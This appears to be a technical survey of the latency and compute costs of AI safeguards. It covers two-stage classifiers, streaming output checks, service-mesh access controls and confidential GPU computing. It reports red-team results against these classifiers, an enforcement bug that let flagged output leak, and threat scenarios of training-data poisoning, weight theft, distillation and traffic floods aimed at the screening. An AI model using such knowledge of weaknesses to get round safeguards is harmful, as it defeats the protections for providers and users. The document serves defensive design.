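Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the same formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They count only harmless exchanges in *p* because they assume harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic.

As an illustration, let the first stage cost 0.5% of the main model's computation and the second stage 50%.

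| Share escalated (*p*) | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% | 3.25% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 50% | 50.5% |

The formula also explains why Anthropic adopted a probe. Its first two-stage system screened every exchange with a small language model, which used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it inspects, the system averages 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Improving the second stage could therefore save little, so Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute.

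The provider controls *p* through the threshold. A higher threshold saves computation, but the stronger classifier does not inspect exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%.

*p* can also rise without any change by the provider. A university chemistry department might sign up, or an attacker might send floods of prompts that the probe flags. In the example above, a rise from 1% to 10% multiplies the computation needed for screening by 5.5, and a provider that had planned for 1% would be short of processors. A classifier for extraction, such as the one Anthropic introduced against distillation, could have a permanently higher *p*, because a lightweight first stage may not reliably distinguish a distiller's prompts from ordinary ones.

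### What the final system cost

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four designs, measuring the cost of each against their own rebuilt version of the older safeguards. They defined a serious weakness as an approach that got more than five of eight prohibited questions answered, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computation compared with the older safeguards | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
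|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Part of the savings came from newer classifier models and better engineering, which had already cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of three before Anthropic added a first stage.

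Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0. That fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a smaller main model, because the second-stage classifier would need the same computation while the main model needed less.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which classifiers scored real traffic without deciding what users saw. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the earlier rate of 0.38%. But the rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

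The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so out of a million exchanges it would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. Frequent false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to extra computation instead of refusals.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, and no approach worked on all eight questions. Finding only one is weak evidence of an improvement. At the older system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions since the earlier tests.

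Google DeepMind reached a similar design independently of Anthropic's product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses probes to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. If the probe costs almost nothing, the formula implies that about 2% of prompts went to the language model. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones, and that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

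### Screening before the answer

The delay a check adds depends on whether the model or the user has to wait for it, so a 23.7% overhead in computation does not make answers 23.7% slower.

*Protect* (2025), which describes a set of classifiers for companies, reports a median of 65 milliseconds to reach a decision on text and 107 milliseconds on an image. In the hypothetical service with a time to first token of 500 milliseconds, a 65-millisecond check that runs before the model starts would lengthen that time by 13%. If the classifier runs while the model reads the prompt and finishes before the model does, the user notices no delay, but the provider wastes some computation on prompts that the classifier then blocks.

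Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that two-stage screening delays only the escalated prompts. If the second stage took 65 milliseconds and 5.5% of prompts were escalated, the average delay across all prompts would be 3.6 milliseconds, but one prompt in 18 would be delayed by the full 65.

### Screening after the answer

A classifier that waits for the complete answer judges with the most context. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 36 milliseconds per check with a 4-billion-parameter classifier. That adds about half a percent to the latency of a 6.5-second answer.

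The larger drawback is that the provider can no longer stream the answer. It has to hold back every word until the check is complete, so the time to first token in the hypothetical service rises from 0.5 to about 6.5 seconds. If it streams the answer anyway and checks it afterwards, the user has already read whatever the classifier flags.

### Screening while the model writes

Streaming also lets the provider stop an answer partway through. Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier updated its score at every token, and the service ended the answer as soon as the score passed a threshold. To test whether this was soon enough, they cut off 10,000 recorded answers to attack prompts at the point where the classifier would have ended them. In 1.17% of cases, the text the user would have seen was already harmful.

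The enforcement point also has to act on the decision immediately. During tests of the prototype, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's approach seemed to defeat the classifier until Anthropic traced its success to this error.

A provider can avoid showing unchecked text by holding back each sentence until a classifier has checked it. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers at different speeds. The average answer had 160 tokens, which they split into 16 pieces. Pausing the model for a 36-millisecond check after each piece would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the model wrote the next piece during each check, only the last check would add to the total, and the delay would be 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a piece in about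 31 milliseconds, which is less than a check takes, so the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

These totals do not include the longer wait for the first words. In the hypothetical service, the tenth token is ready after 680 milliseconds and its check ends at 716. The user therefore starts reading 216 milliseconds later than without the check, although the whole answer arrives only 36 milliseconds later.

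More frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Yu and colleagues' classifier flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, averaged over five benchmarks. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because such benchmarks contain many safe answers to provocative questions.

### When the classifier is slower than the model

Checking every token leaves less time for each check. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that scores one token while the main model writes the next, so it causes a delay only if its step takes longer than the model's. On one H100, a data-centre GPU, a classifier step took 22.2 milliseconds for a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 answers at once, or 0.37 milliseconds per token when divided among the 64 answers.

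The 0.37 milliseconds is a measure of capacity, since each of the 64 users still waits for the full step. If the hypothetical service released each token only after its check, the gap between tokens would grow from 20 to 23.7 milliseconds, and a 300-token answer would take about 1.1 seconds longer. The developers expect that further optimisation could make the step for a single answer much faster.

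The same classifier can therefore slow one model but not another. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports 9.8 milliseconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 99.2 for one with 70 billion. A classifier that takes 23.7 milliseconds would keep up with the larger model but slow the smaller one to less than half its speed. This comparison is rough because the hardware differs.

Probes have an advantage here too, because their input is ready as soon as the model has processed a token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a small network that chooses which layers to read at each token and checks the token before release. The network has about 16 million parameters, or 0.2% of the 8-billion-parameter model it guards.

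## Mutual TLS and access checks between services: the measured delay

Zero trust makes internal programs identify themselves and checks their calls against policy, which limits an intruder who has taken over one of the programs behind the gateway. A content classifier does not stop this intruder, who can contact the other programs directly. In published tests, the added delay ranged from a fraction of a millisecond to hundreds of milliseconds. Most of it comes from the software that carries out the checks, and very little from encryption.

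### What happens during a call

Suppose the gateway of an AI service passes a prompt to the model server. The call goes through these steps:

1. The gateway opens a connection, and the two sides exchange certificates. Each checks that a trusted authority issued the other's certificate and that the other side holds the matching private key.
2. They agree on temporary keys, which encrypt everything they send over this connection.
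3. The gateway sends the request with a signed token that identifies the customer. The receiving side checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it names this service as the recipient.
4. The receiving side looks up whether policy lets the gateway make this request for this customer.
5. If policy allows the request, it goes to the model server. The receiving side logs the caller, the request and the decision.

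Two services exchange certificates and agree on keys once per connection, during the mutual TLS handshake. Encryption, token checks, policy checks and logging happen on every request.

Programs can check signed tokens locally. Other tokens are random strings that only the identity provider can interpret, so checking one requires a network request. However, the provider can cancel these tokens immediately.

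### Sidecars and shared proxies

A service mesh carries out these checks in proxies, so developers don't have to write them into each program. In the traditional design, every program has its own proxy, called a sidecar. The operating system diverts the program's traffic to the sidecar, so one connection between two programs becomes three: caller to its sidecar, sidecar to sidecar, and sidecar to receiver. Inside each sidecar, messages pass through a chain of filters. According to *Sidecars on the Central Lane* (2023), these filters can encrypt traffic, restrict which services may call an interface, or tag requests for tracing.

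Some newer designs share proxies among programs. Istio, a widely used mesh, offers both sidecars, which run a proxy called Envoy, and a shared design called Ambient mode. Ambient mode puts one small proxy, ztunnel, on each machine to handle encryption and identity, and adds a larger shared proxy, called a waypoint, where operators want rules about individual requests. Cilium, another mesh, enforces connection rules inside the Linux kernel and sends traffic to one Envoy proxy per machine when it has to inspect requests. Linkerd keeps sidecars but uses its own lightweight proxy.

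Sharing one proxy among the programs on a machine can save a lot of memory. Istio's *Performance and Scalability* reports that at 1,000 requests a second, a sidecar uses about 0.20 virtual processors and 60 MB of memory, while ztunnel uses 0.06 and 12 MB. At that rate, 2,000 sidecars would use 120 GB. If the same 2,000 programs ran on 100 machines, 100 ztunnels would need only 1.2 GB, or somewhat more because each would carry the traffic of 20 programs. But an intruder who takes over a shared proxy can misuse the identities of every program on that machine.

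### Which attacks the checks stop

The protection depends on how much of a request the proxy reads. Mostafaei and Van Liempd (2026), in *Meshlib*, give the example of a login service that looks up users in an account service. An intruder who controls the login service could use the same connection to create a secret account. Both requests go to the same address and port, so a rule that checks only the connection cannot distinguish them. A rule that reads the method and path of each request can allow the lookup and reject the request to create an account.

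The same applies to training data and model files. The table assumes that the programs reach storage through a web interface.

| What the intruder does | Rule about connections | Rule about requests |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the chat gateway to contact the training store | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Uses a training program with read access to overwrite the dataset | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Uses a server that may read one model file to read another in the same store | Allows it | Blocks it |
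| Uses the program that stores crawled pages to add poisoned ones | Allows it | Allows it |

The mesh therefore blocks several routes to poisoning and weight theft, but an intruder who compromises a program can still do anything that program is permitted to do. A model server has to read its own model, so someone who controls the server can read it too, though an egress rule may stop them from sending it elsewhere. Attackers can also still extract a model through ordinary queries or poison pages that the crawler collects.

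### Encryption takes little time

Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024, *Technical Report*) compared mutual TLS in four service meshes. A load generator sent requests to a simple web server, which waited 200 milliseconds before answering to imitate real work. The researchers tested 320, 3,200 and 12,800 requests per second over 160, 1,600 and 6,400 connections, and each test ran for five minutes. Each machine had eight virtual processors and 8 GB of memory.

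In the first test, mutual TLS ran directly in the two programs, without a mesh. It increased the 99th-percentile latency, which 99% of requests stay below, by at most 3%. Processor and memory use rose by up to 100%.

They then let each mesh handle the encryption. The table shows the results at 3,200 requests per second between two machines. Without a mesh, the 99th-percentile latency was 0.22 seconds, and the two programs together used 0.20 processor cores and 223 MiB of memory.

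| Mesh | Added 99th-percentile latency | Added processor cores | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istio with sidecars | 0.37 s | 1.48 | 528 MiB |
| Istio Ambient | 0.03 s | 0.47 | 183 MiB |
| Linkerd | 0.08 s | 0.37 | 108 MiB |
| Cilium | 0.22 s | 0.13 | 187 MiB |

At the highest load, Istio's sidecars were so slow that the load generator reached only 6,868 of the intended 12,800 requests per second. Cilium does not encrypt traffic between programs on the same machine, so the same-machine results are not a comparison of equal protection. Those results are also unclear, because the paper's text describes Cilium as much faster on the same machine, while the table gives the same increase as between machines.

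To find out why Istio was slow, Bremler Barr and colleagues measured its maximum throughput with different features switched off. With mutual TLS, Istio handled 95% fewer requests than the same system without a mesh. Turning off encryption hardly helped, but when the team also stopped the proxy from parsing HTTP, throughput rose nearly fivefold. That would still be only about a quarter of the throughput without a mesh, so passing traffic through a proxy also slowed the system substantially.

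### Proxying and parsing take most of it

Zhu, She and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Overheads of Service Mesh Sidecars*, measured how long each part of an Envoy sidecar takes. They sent 100-byte messages to a test program at 30,000 requests per second and timed the relevant functions. Envoy can forward traffic as a plain TCP stream without reading the requests, or it can parse them as HTTP or gRPC, a format that many internal services use. The times below are for one sidecar, in microseconds (thousandths of a millisecond), and exclude encryption.

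| Work | TCP | HTTP | gRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data between program, kernel and proxy | 36 | 37 | 39 |
| Parsing the message | None | 122 | 147 |
| Other work in the proxy | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 165 | 192 |

A call that passes through two sidecars would therefore take about 0.33 milliseconds longer with HTTP. Parsing accounts for about three quarters of that, and the receiving program then parses the message again.

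Extra filters add to the delay. A rate limit took 8 microseconds, while a filter that recorded traffic in a file took 156, nearly as long as the rest of the proxy's work. Even a filter that did nothing took 81 microseconds when written in the scripting language Lua. A proxy can also log after it has sent the response, as Istio does when it collects measurements. This does not delay the current request, but the next one may have to wait until the proxy has finished.

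Zhu and colleagues found that they could predict the latency of a component *x* from the size of the message, *s*:

$$\text{latency}_x = L_x + s\,l_x$$

Here *Lₓ* is the fixed time per message and *lₓ* the time per byte. Summing over all components gives the sidecar's delay. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a 16 KB message took only about 30% longer than a 100-byte one. Prompts can be much larger. The average exchange in Anthropic's test of its first classifiers had about 19,300 input tokens, or roughly 77 KB at four bytes per token. The formula already underestimated the delay for the largest messages Zhu and colleagues tried, so it may not hold for a prompt of that size.

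In complete applications, these small delays accumulate along a chain of calls. Zhu and colleagues tested a hotel-booking system with 17 services and an online shop with 11, near the highest load the machines could sustain. Sidecars that parsed gRPC increased latency by up to 269% and processor use by up to 163%. Sidecars that only forwarded TCP increased latency by up to 61% and processor use by up to 92%.

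### Newer comparisons

In Linkerd's own comparison (Linkerd, 2025), its mesh was faster than both versions of Istio. At 200 requests per second, Istio's sidecars added 19.9 milliseconds to the 99th-percentile latency and its Ambient version added about 1.4, while Linkerd was almost 3 milliseconds faster than no mesh. A proxy is unlikely to speed up a request, so the differences of a few milliseconds are probably noise. Linkerd also discarded the two worst of every five runs, which makes tail latencies look better.

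Bremler Barr and colleagues found Ambient faster than Linkerd. Their comparison lists only ztunnel as Ambient's proxy, whereas Linkerd's test also gave Ambient a waypoint that parsed HTTP. Ambient's advantage may therefore disappear when operators need rules about requests, such as one that lets a service read a training set but not overwrite it.

A benchmark on the software site DZone reports smaller delays for one service. The 99th-percentile latency was 1.12 milliseconds without a mesh, 3.6 with Ambient and 4.72 with Istio's sidecars.

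Mostafaei and Van Liempd measured Cilium's latency and processor use and found that both roughly tripled when it inspected HTTP, with parsing causing 62% to 77% of the extra latency. Their system, Meshlib, avoids parsing messages twice by enforcing rules about requests in a library inside the receiving program, which has to parse each request anyway. With 126 policies across 37 services of a train-booking application, Meshlib had lower latency than Istio, Linkerd and ordinary Cilium. The test ran on one machine, and the application's database became overloaded above 100 requests per second, so the results do not show how Meshlib performs in a large system.

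Moving the check into the application weakens the separation between proxies and application code that NIST asks for. Zhu and colleagues had warned that a malicious program could circumvent a proxy inside its own process. Meshlib reduces this risk by checking calls in the service that receives them. For example, an intruder in the login service cannot switch off the account service's check without also taking over the account service, which would already give them control of the accounts.

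### Costs that occur once

A handshake delays only the first request on a connection. If it takes time *h*, the connection carries *n* requests and the other checks take time *c* per request, the average delay per request is

$$\frac{h}{n} + c$$

The 3% increase that Bremler Barr and colleagues measured mainly reflects the work of encrypting data on open connections. Each connection in their test could carry two requests a second for five minutes, or 600 in total, so a handshake that took 10 milliseconds would add an average of 0.017 milliseconds per request. If a program opened a new connection for every request, the handshake would add the full 10 milliseconds to each one.

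Starting a session can also add delay beyond the network handshake. Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source gateway for AI traffic, encrypts the session identifiers it gives to programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. With the default settings, this adds tens of milliseconds to each new session. Operators can reduce the delay to one or two milliseconds by deriving the encryption key with about 100 rounds of computation instead of 100,000. However, with fewer rounds, an attacker can test guesses faster if the secret behind the key is weak.

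### Measurements on AI traffic

No published test appears to isolate mutual TLS or policy checks on AI inference traffic. The closest is a test of a whole gateway, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) by the cloud-software company VMware. The test sent traffic through Envoy AI Gateway to an external model and to a 120-billion-parameter model on four H100 GPUs. The load simulated requests from people, automated agents and programs that submit large blocks of text.

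Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway Latency* reports an average response time of 14.291 seconds at the model and 14.293 seconds at the client, so the gateway added about 2 milliseconds, or 0.01%. The same delay would be about 2% of the average time to first token, which was 103 milliseconds. The system reached its limit at 224 simultaneous users because the GPUs could not work faster, while the gateway's delay stayed the same.

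Tetrate sells a product based on this gateway, although VMware ran the test. Tetrate notes that the test did not have every governance policy enabled. The test measured one gateway at the edge of the service, not a chain of checked calls behind it. Early runs showed delays of 3.5 to 6.2 seconds, over a thousand times what the gateway normally adds, because one wrong setting made the proxy start far more threads than its share of the processor could run.

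Other AI tests did not measure the delay that mutual TLS and access checks add between cloud services. agentgateway (2026) compared its gateway with ordinary network routing on 16 H100 GPUs to measure the work of choosing the least busy model server. *Categorical Framework for Quantum-Resistant Zero-Trust AI Security* (Cherkaoui, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) reports an average latency below a millisecond for zero-trust access to AI models, but the checks ran on small ESP32 microcontrollers.

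Even a test on AI traffic can miss the delay from access checks, depending on where timing starts. A request may pass through an authentication gateway, a content filter and a load balancer before it reaches the model, so a time measured at the model server leaves out any delay before the prompt arrives there. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), an unfinished draft, notes that time to first token depends on where engineers measure it.

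### Six internal calls

Suppose one request to an AI service leads to six internal calls, one after another, and the mesh adds 2 milliseconds to each. This is more than the 0.33 milliseconds that Zhu and colleagues' figures imply for two HTTP sidecars, and slightly less than the increases in DZone's 99th-percentile results. The total is

$$6 \times 2\text{ ms} = 12\text{ ms}$$

| Service | Response without checks | Response with checks | Increase |
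|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, time to first token | 500 ms | 512 ms | 2.4% |
| Language model, whole 300-token answer | 6,480 ms | 6,492 ms | 0.2% |
| Image classifier, whole response | 20 ms | 32 ms | 60% |

If three of the six calls run at the same time, the user waits for only the slowest of the three, and the total falls to about 8 milliseconds. Returning tokens also pass through the proxies, but the model generates each token without waiting for the previous one to arrive. Each token therefore arrives a little later, while the gap between tokens stays the same. The delay accumulates only if a proxy holds tokens to send several together, or cannot keep up.

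The mesh also takes little capacity from a language model, because its proxies run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. If each prompt involves six calls and each call passes through two sidecars, 100 prompts per second produce 1,200 sidecar passes per second. Istio's figure is 0.20 virtual processors per 1,000 requests per second, so the sidecars would need about 0.24 in total. Long prompts and streamed answers would increase this. An image classifier handling 10,000 pictures per second would need about 24 virtual processors for the same checks, even if each picture were only 1 KB.

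### Cached decisions and revoked permissions

A policy check takes longest when the enforcement point has to ask a decision service on another machine. To avoid this, it can store each decision for a limited time and reuse it. If calls from the same program for the same permission arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per second, and the cache keeps a decision for *T* seconds, the share of calls that still need a lookup is about

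$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda T}$$

If access decisions are cached for five minutes, a caller making ten calls a second needs a lookup for only one call in 3,001. If each lookup takes 5 milliseconds, the average delay falls to less than 0.002 milliseconds per call. At one call an hour, 92% of calls still need a lookup. Caching works well for a gateway that constantly calls the same model server, but less well when the decision depends on which of a million occasional customers sent the prompt.

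Caching access decisions is risky because a program can keep its access after an administrator revokes it. If the revocation comes just after the cache stores an approval, the access lasts almost five more minutes. At 1 GB per second, an intruder could copy a 140 GB model in 140 seconds. Adding 250 poisoned documents of the size Souly and colleagues used would take less than a second, because they total only about 1.7 MB of text. A shorter cache lifetime can therefore interrupt the theft of a large model, but it would rarely stop poisoning in time.

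For training data and model files, the safest arrangement is to check permission on every call instead of caching earlier decisions. These calls are infrequent and seldom on the request path, so customers hardly notice the delay. Caching decisions for a short time is easier to justify for prompts. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign against Claude, five extra minutes of access would have yielded only about 10,000 exchanges.

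Delays from tokens and caches can also add up. Suppose a token listing a customer's permissions is valid for 15 minutes, and the cache keeps approvals for five. If the cache stores an approval just before the token expires, the customer could keep a revoked permission for nearly 20 minutes. Operators can prevent this by making the cached decision expire with the token. If the proxy checks a rule only when a connection opens, the connection can continue under an outdated rule until it closes. This is one reason to end connections regularly, as NIST advises.

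The control plane can send changes to the enforcement points instead of waiting for old decisions to expire. In Meshlib, the control plane numbers each version of the policy and sends it over a permanently open connection. The library confirms the version before it takes effect, and rejects calls from addresses it does not recognise. Each request then needs only a local check. A revocation takes effect once the update arrives, which can take longer in a large mesh. Istio recommends running more copies of its control plane to shorten that time.

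If the open connection fails, the enforcement point receives no updates and cannot check whether a permission is still valid. When Meshlib cannot reach the control plane, it returns the work to Cilium's ordinary proxy. A system without such a fallback must either keep applying old decisions or reject requests. An operator could make this choice separately for each resource, for example by letting the gateway accept prompts for a few more minutes while the training store rejects all writes.

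## Confidential computing on GPUs: the cost of protecting a model in use

Access checks between services do not protect a model from someone who controls the machine it runs on. Encrypting the stored file does not help either, because the server has to decrypt the parameters to compute with them. Anyone with administrator rights can then read them from memory, and so can whoever runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. On a rented server, the cloud operator runs the hypervisor. Customers' prompts and the model's answers are exposed in the same way, because they pass through the same memory.

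Confidential computing closes this gap by isolating the running program in protected memory. It matters most to a company that rents GPUs or installs its model in someone else's data centre. A provider with its own machines can also use it to protect the model from its own administrators and from intruders who gain administrator rights.

### A confidential session, step by step

On Nvidia systems, a session combines a protected virtual machine on the ordinary processor with a protected mode on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, describe most of the mechanism. With an encrypted model file, a session runs roughly as follows:

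1. The processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The hardware also detects attempts to alter this memory. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It blocks the host from reading its memory and sets up an encrypted session with the virtual machine.
3. The processor signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded, and the GPU signs a report about itself. Certificates link both signatures to the manufacturers. This is the attestation.
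4. A key service, which the model's owner runs elsewhere, compares this evidence with a list of approved software and hardware. If everything matches, it sends the model's decryption key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the model and encrypts it again for the trip to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the encrypted data goes through a shared area called a bounce buffer. Both sides count the transfers and use the count in the encryption, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old message.
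6. The GPU decrypts the parameters into its own memory and computes with them there. Prompts and answers take the same encrypted route.

In zero-trust terms, the key-release service is a policy decision point that uses attestation to check the machine's state. If an operator starts a modified virtual machine to copy the model, the machine's measurement will be different and the service will not release the key.

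### What the protection covers

Confidential computing can stop a host administrator from stealing model weights, because the administrator sees only encrypted data outside the protected memory. A signature check can detect changes to the model files until the server loads them, and the hardware then prevents the host from tampering with the loaded model.

Confidential computing does not protect the model from software inside the virtual machine. With TDX, the owner has to trust the entire operating system there, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Intel's older SGX isolates a single program, which leaves less software to trust but is harder to use. In either case, an intruder who exploits a flaw in the program running the model can read the parameters. Attestation does not reveal such a flaw, because it only identifies the software that the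 machine loaded.

A backdoor that a model has already learned from poisoned data is part of its parameters, so the hardware protects it along with the rest. Attackers can also still extract the model through permitted queries.

### Why transfers cost more than computation

Most of a language model's computation happens on the GPU. The GPU's computing speed limits how fast it can process the prompt, as Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Cloud*. To generate the answer, the GPU has to read all the parameters from its memory for each token, so memory speed becomes the limit. If the model fits in the GPU's memory, neither phase needs to move the parameters to or from the CPU.

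Copying data between the CPU and the GPU is much slower in confidential mode. Tan and colleagues timed copies of different sizes to an Nvidia H100, a Hopper-generation GPU.

| Data copied | Time in normal mode | Time in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 1.4 µs | 14.9 µs |
| 128 KB | 1.2 µs | 22.8 µs |
| 1 MB | 1.2 µs | 162.5 µs |
| 32 MB | 1.4 µs | 5,252 µs |

In normal mode, the program only has to start the copy and can then continue with other work, so these times barely depend on the size of the copy. In confidential mode, it has to wait while the processor encrypts the data. The sustained speed for large copies fell from 55.3 to 5.8 GB per second.

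Suppose a step of the model's work normally takes time *T*. If the step crosses between processor and GPU *n* times and moves *s* bytes in total, confidential mode lengthens it by roughly this share:

$$\text{relative increase} = \frac{n\tau + s\left(\dfrac{1}{b_{\text{conf}}}-\dfrac{1}{b_{\text{normal}}}\right)}{T}$$

Here *τ* is the extra fixed time per crossing, and the two values of *b* are the transfer speeds. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes, so *s* is tiny when the model stays on the GPU. The increase should then be small and shrink further as the computation in each step grows. If the GPU has to fetch parameters from the processor's memory for every token, *s* is many gigabytes and the transfers take up most of the time.

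### Models that fit on the GPU

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the main early benchmark, tested models that fit on one GPU. The requests came from recorded chatbot conversations, with prompts and answers totalling up to 1,500 tokens. The table shows results for an H100 NVL with 94 GB of memory handling one request at a time (a batch size of one). The last column is calculated from the two speeds.

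| Model | Normal tokens per second | Confidential tokens per second | Loss | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 132.4 | 123.3 | 6.8% | 0.56 ms |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | 69.8 | 66.6 | 4.6% | 0.69 ms |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, 4-bit | 2.48 | 2.48 | None measurable | None measurable |

The two smaller models lost different percentages but similar amounts of time per token, as the formula predicts for a nearly fixed delay. The largest model took about 400 milliseconds per token, so an extra 0.6 milliseconds would be 0.15%, too little to notice. But 2.5 tokens per second is too slow for most chat services, so the result does not show that a well-tuned 70-billion-parameter model would run without a penalty. On the newer H200, the same model lost 2.3%, or about 5.6 milliseconds per token, which is more than a fixed delay of about 0.6 milliseconds can explain.

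The relative increase in time to first token was larger, at 18% to 19%, from 24.2 to 28.8 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 46.3 to 54.6 milliseconds for the 14-billion-parameter model. An extra 5 to 8 milliseconds would be at most 2% of the 500 milliseconds in the hypothetical service. When vLLM set the batch size to serve as many requests as possible, the smallest model's throughput fell by 3.2% on the H100 and 7.6% on the H200.

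Zhu and colleagues also concluded that longer sequences reduce the loss, but the effect in their data was small. On the H100, the smallest model's loss fell from 7.2% for sequences of up to 100 tokens to 6.7% for those above 500. On the H200, the 14-billion-parameter model's loss rose slightly.

Several of the benchmark's researchers work at Phala, which sells confidential computing, but Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found a similar range. They ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a rented H100 NVL and measured throughput losses of 4.4% to 7.5%. Losses were smaller with larger batches and longer prompts.

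Chrapek and colleagues also ran the model on ordinary Intel processors without a GPU, where the processor has to decrypt the parameters from main memory as it works. With 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens, the loss was 4.8% to 6.2% with SGX and 5.5% to 10.7% with TDX. Part of the TDX loss comes from using any virtual machine, which alone caused a loss of 1.8% to 5.4%. The TDX loss grew to between 12% and 24% when the model was spread over two processors, because the hardware also encrypts traffic between them and the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

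A protected CPU can be cheaper than a confidential GPU for small jobs. With prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, confidential GPUs cost up to twice as much per token at small batch sizes. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, where the GPU could use more of its computing power.

### Models that do not fit

OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, needs about 132 GB of memory, but the H100 that Tan and colleagues used has 80 GB. The serving program FlexGen handles this by keeping some of the parameters in the processor's memory and sending them to the GPU when it needs them. At least 52 GB then has to cross on every pass through the model. At the measured speeds, that takes 0.94 seconds in normal mode and 8.9 seconds in confidential mode. If the transfers took up all the time, throughput would fall by

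$$1-\frac{5.83}{55.31} \approx 89\%$$

The measured losses with FlexGen were 82.8% to 88.2%, close to this limit. The tests used 32-token prompts with 128-token answers and 256-token prompts with 32-token answers, and also included a compressed model with 175 billion parameters.

Even a model that fits in GPU memory can run into this problem when the service is busy. While answering, a model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token it has read. If many users' caches fill the GPU, vLLM moves some of them to CPU memory and brings them back later. Confidential mode made little difference to the 60 GB model OPT-30B at low request rates, but reduced its performance by 33.3% to 52.8% once the caches had to move. The 26 GB model OPT-13B left more room for caches and lost at most 23.6%.

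Tan and colleagues' PipeLLM reduces the loss by guessing which data the GPU will need next and encrypting it in advance. The guesses are usually right because serving programs move data in a regular order, such as one layer after another. A wrong guess disturbs the shared transfer count, which PipeLLM corrects with dummy transfers. PipeLLM cut the loss to less than 19.6% when parameters had to move and to between 5.2% and 14.2% when OPT-30B's caches had to move. The dummy transfers may reveal to an observer when the system is moving data, and Tan and colleagues leave open how this affects security.

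An operator can also avoid the transfers by compressing the model. At four bits per parameter, OPT-66B would take up about 33 GB and fit on the GPU, though compression may reduce the quality of its answers.

### Results from 2026

In later tests, losses ranged from almost nothing to 39%, even for models that fit on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid tested the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested the B300, a faster chip of that generation. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an H100 rented from Google's cloud. All losses in this table are reductions in throughput relative to normal mode.

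| Test | Model | Tokens in / out | Simultaneous requests | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Mistral-7B | Not reported / about 1,000 | 100 | 14% |
| Yin and Wang, one B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | About 1,000 / 1,000 | 128 | 21% |
| Yin and Wang, one B300, no overlapping copies in either mode | Qwen3.6-27B | About 1,000 / 1,000 | 128 | 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | Not reported | 64 | 39% |
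| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit | 1,024 / 256 | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
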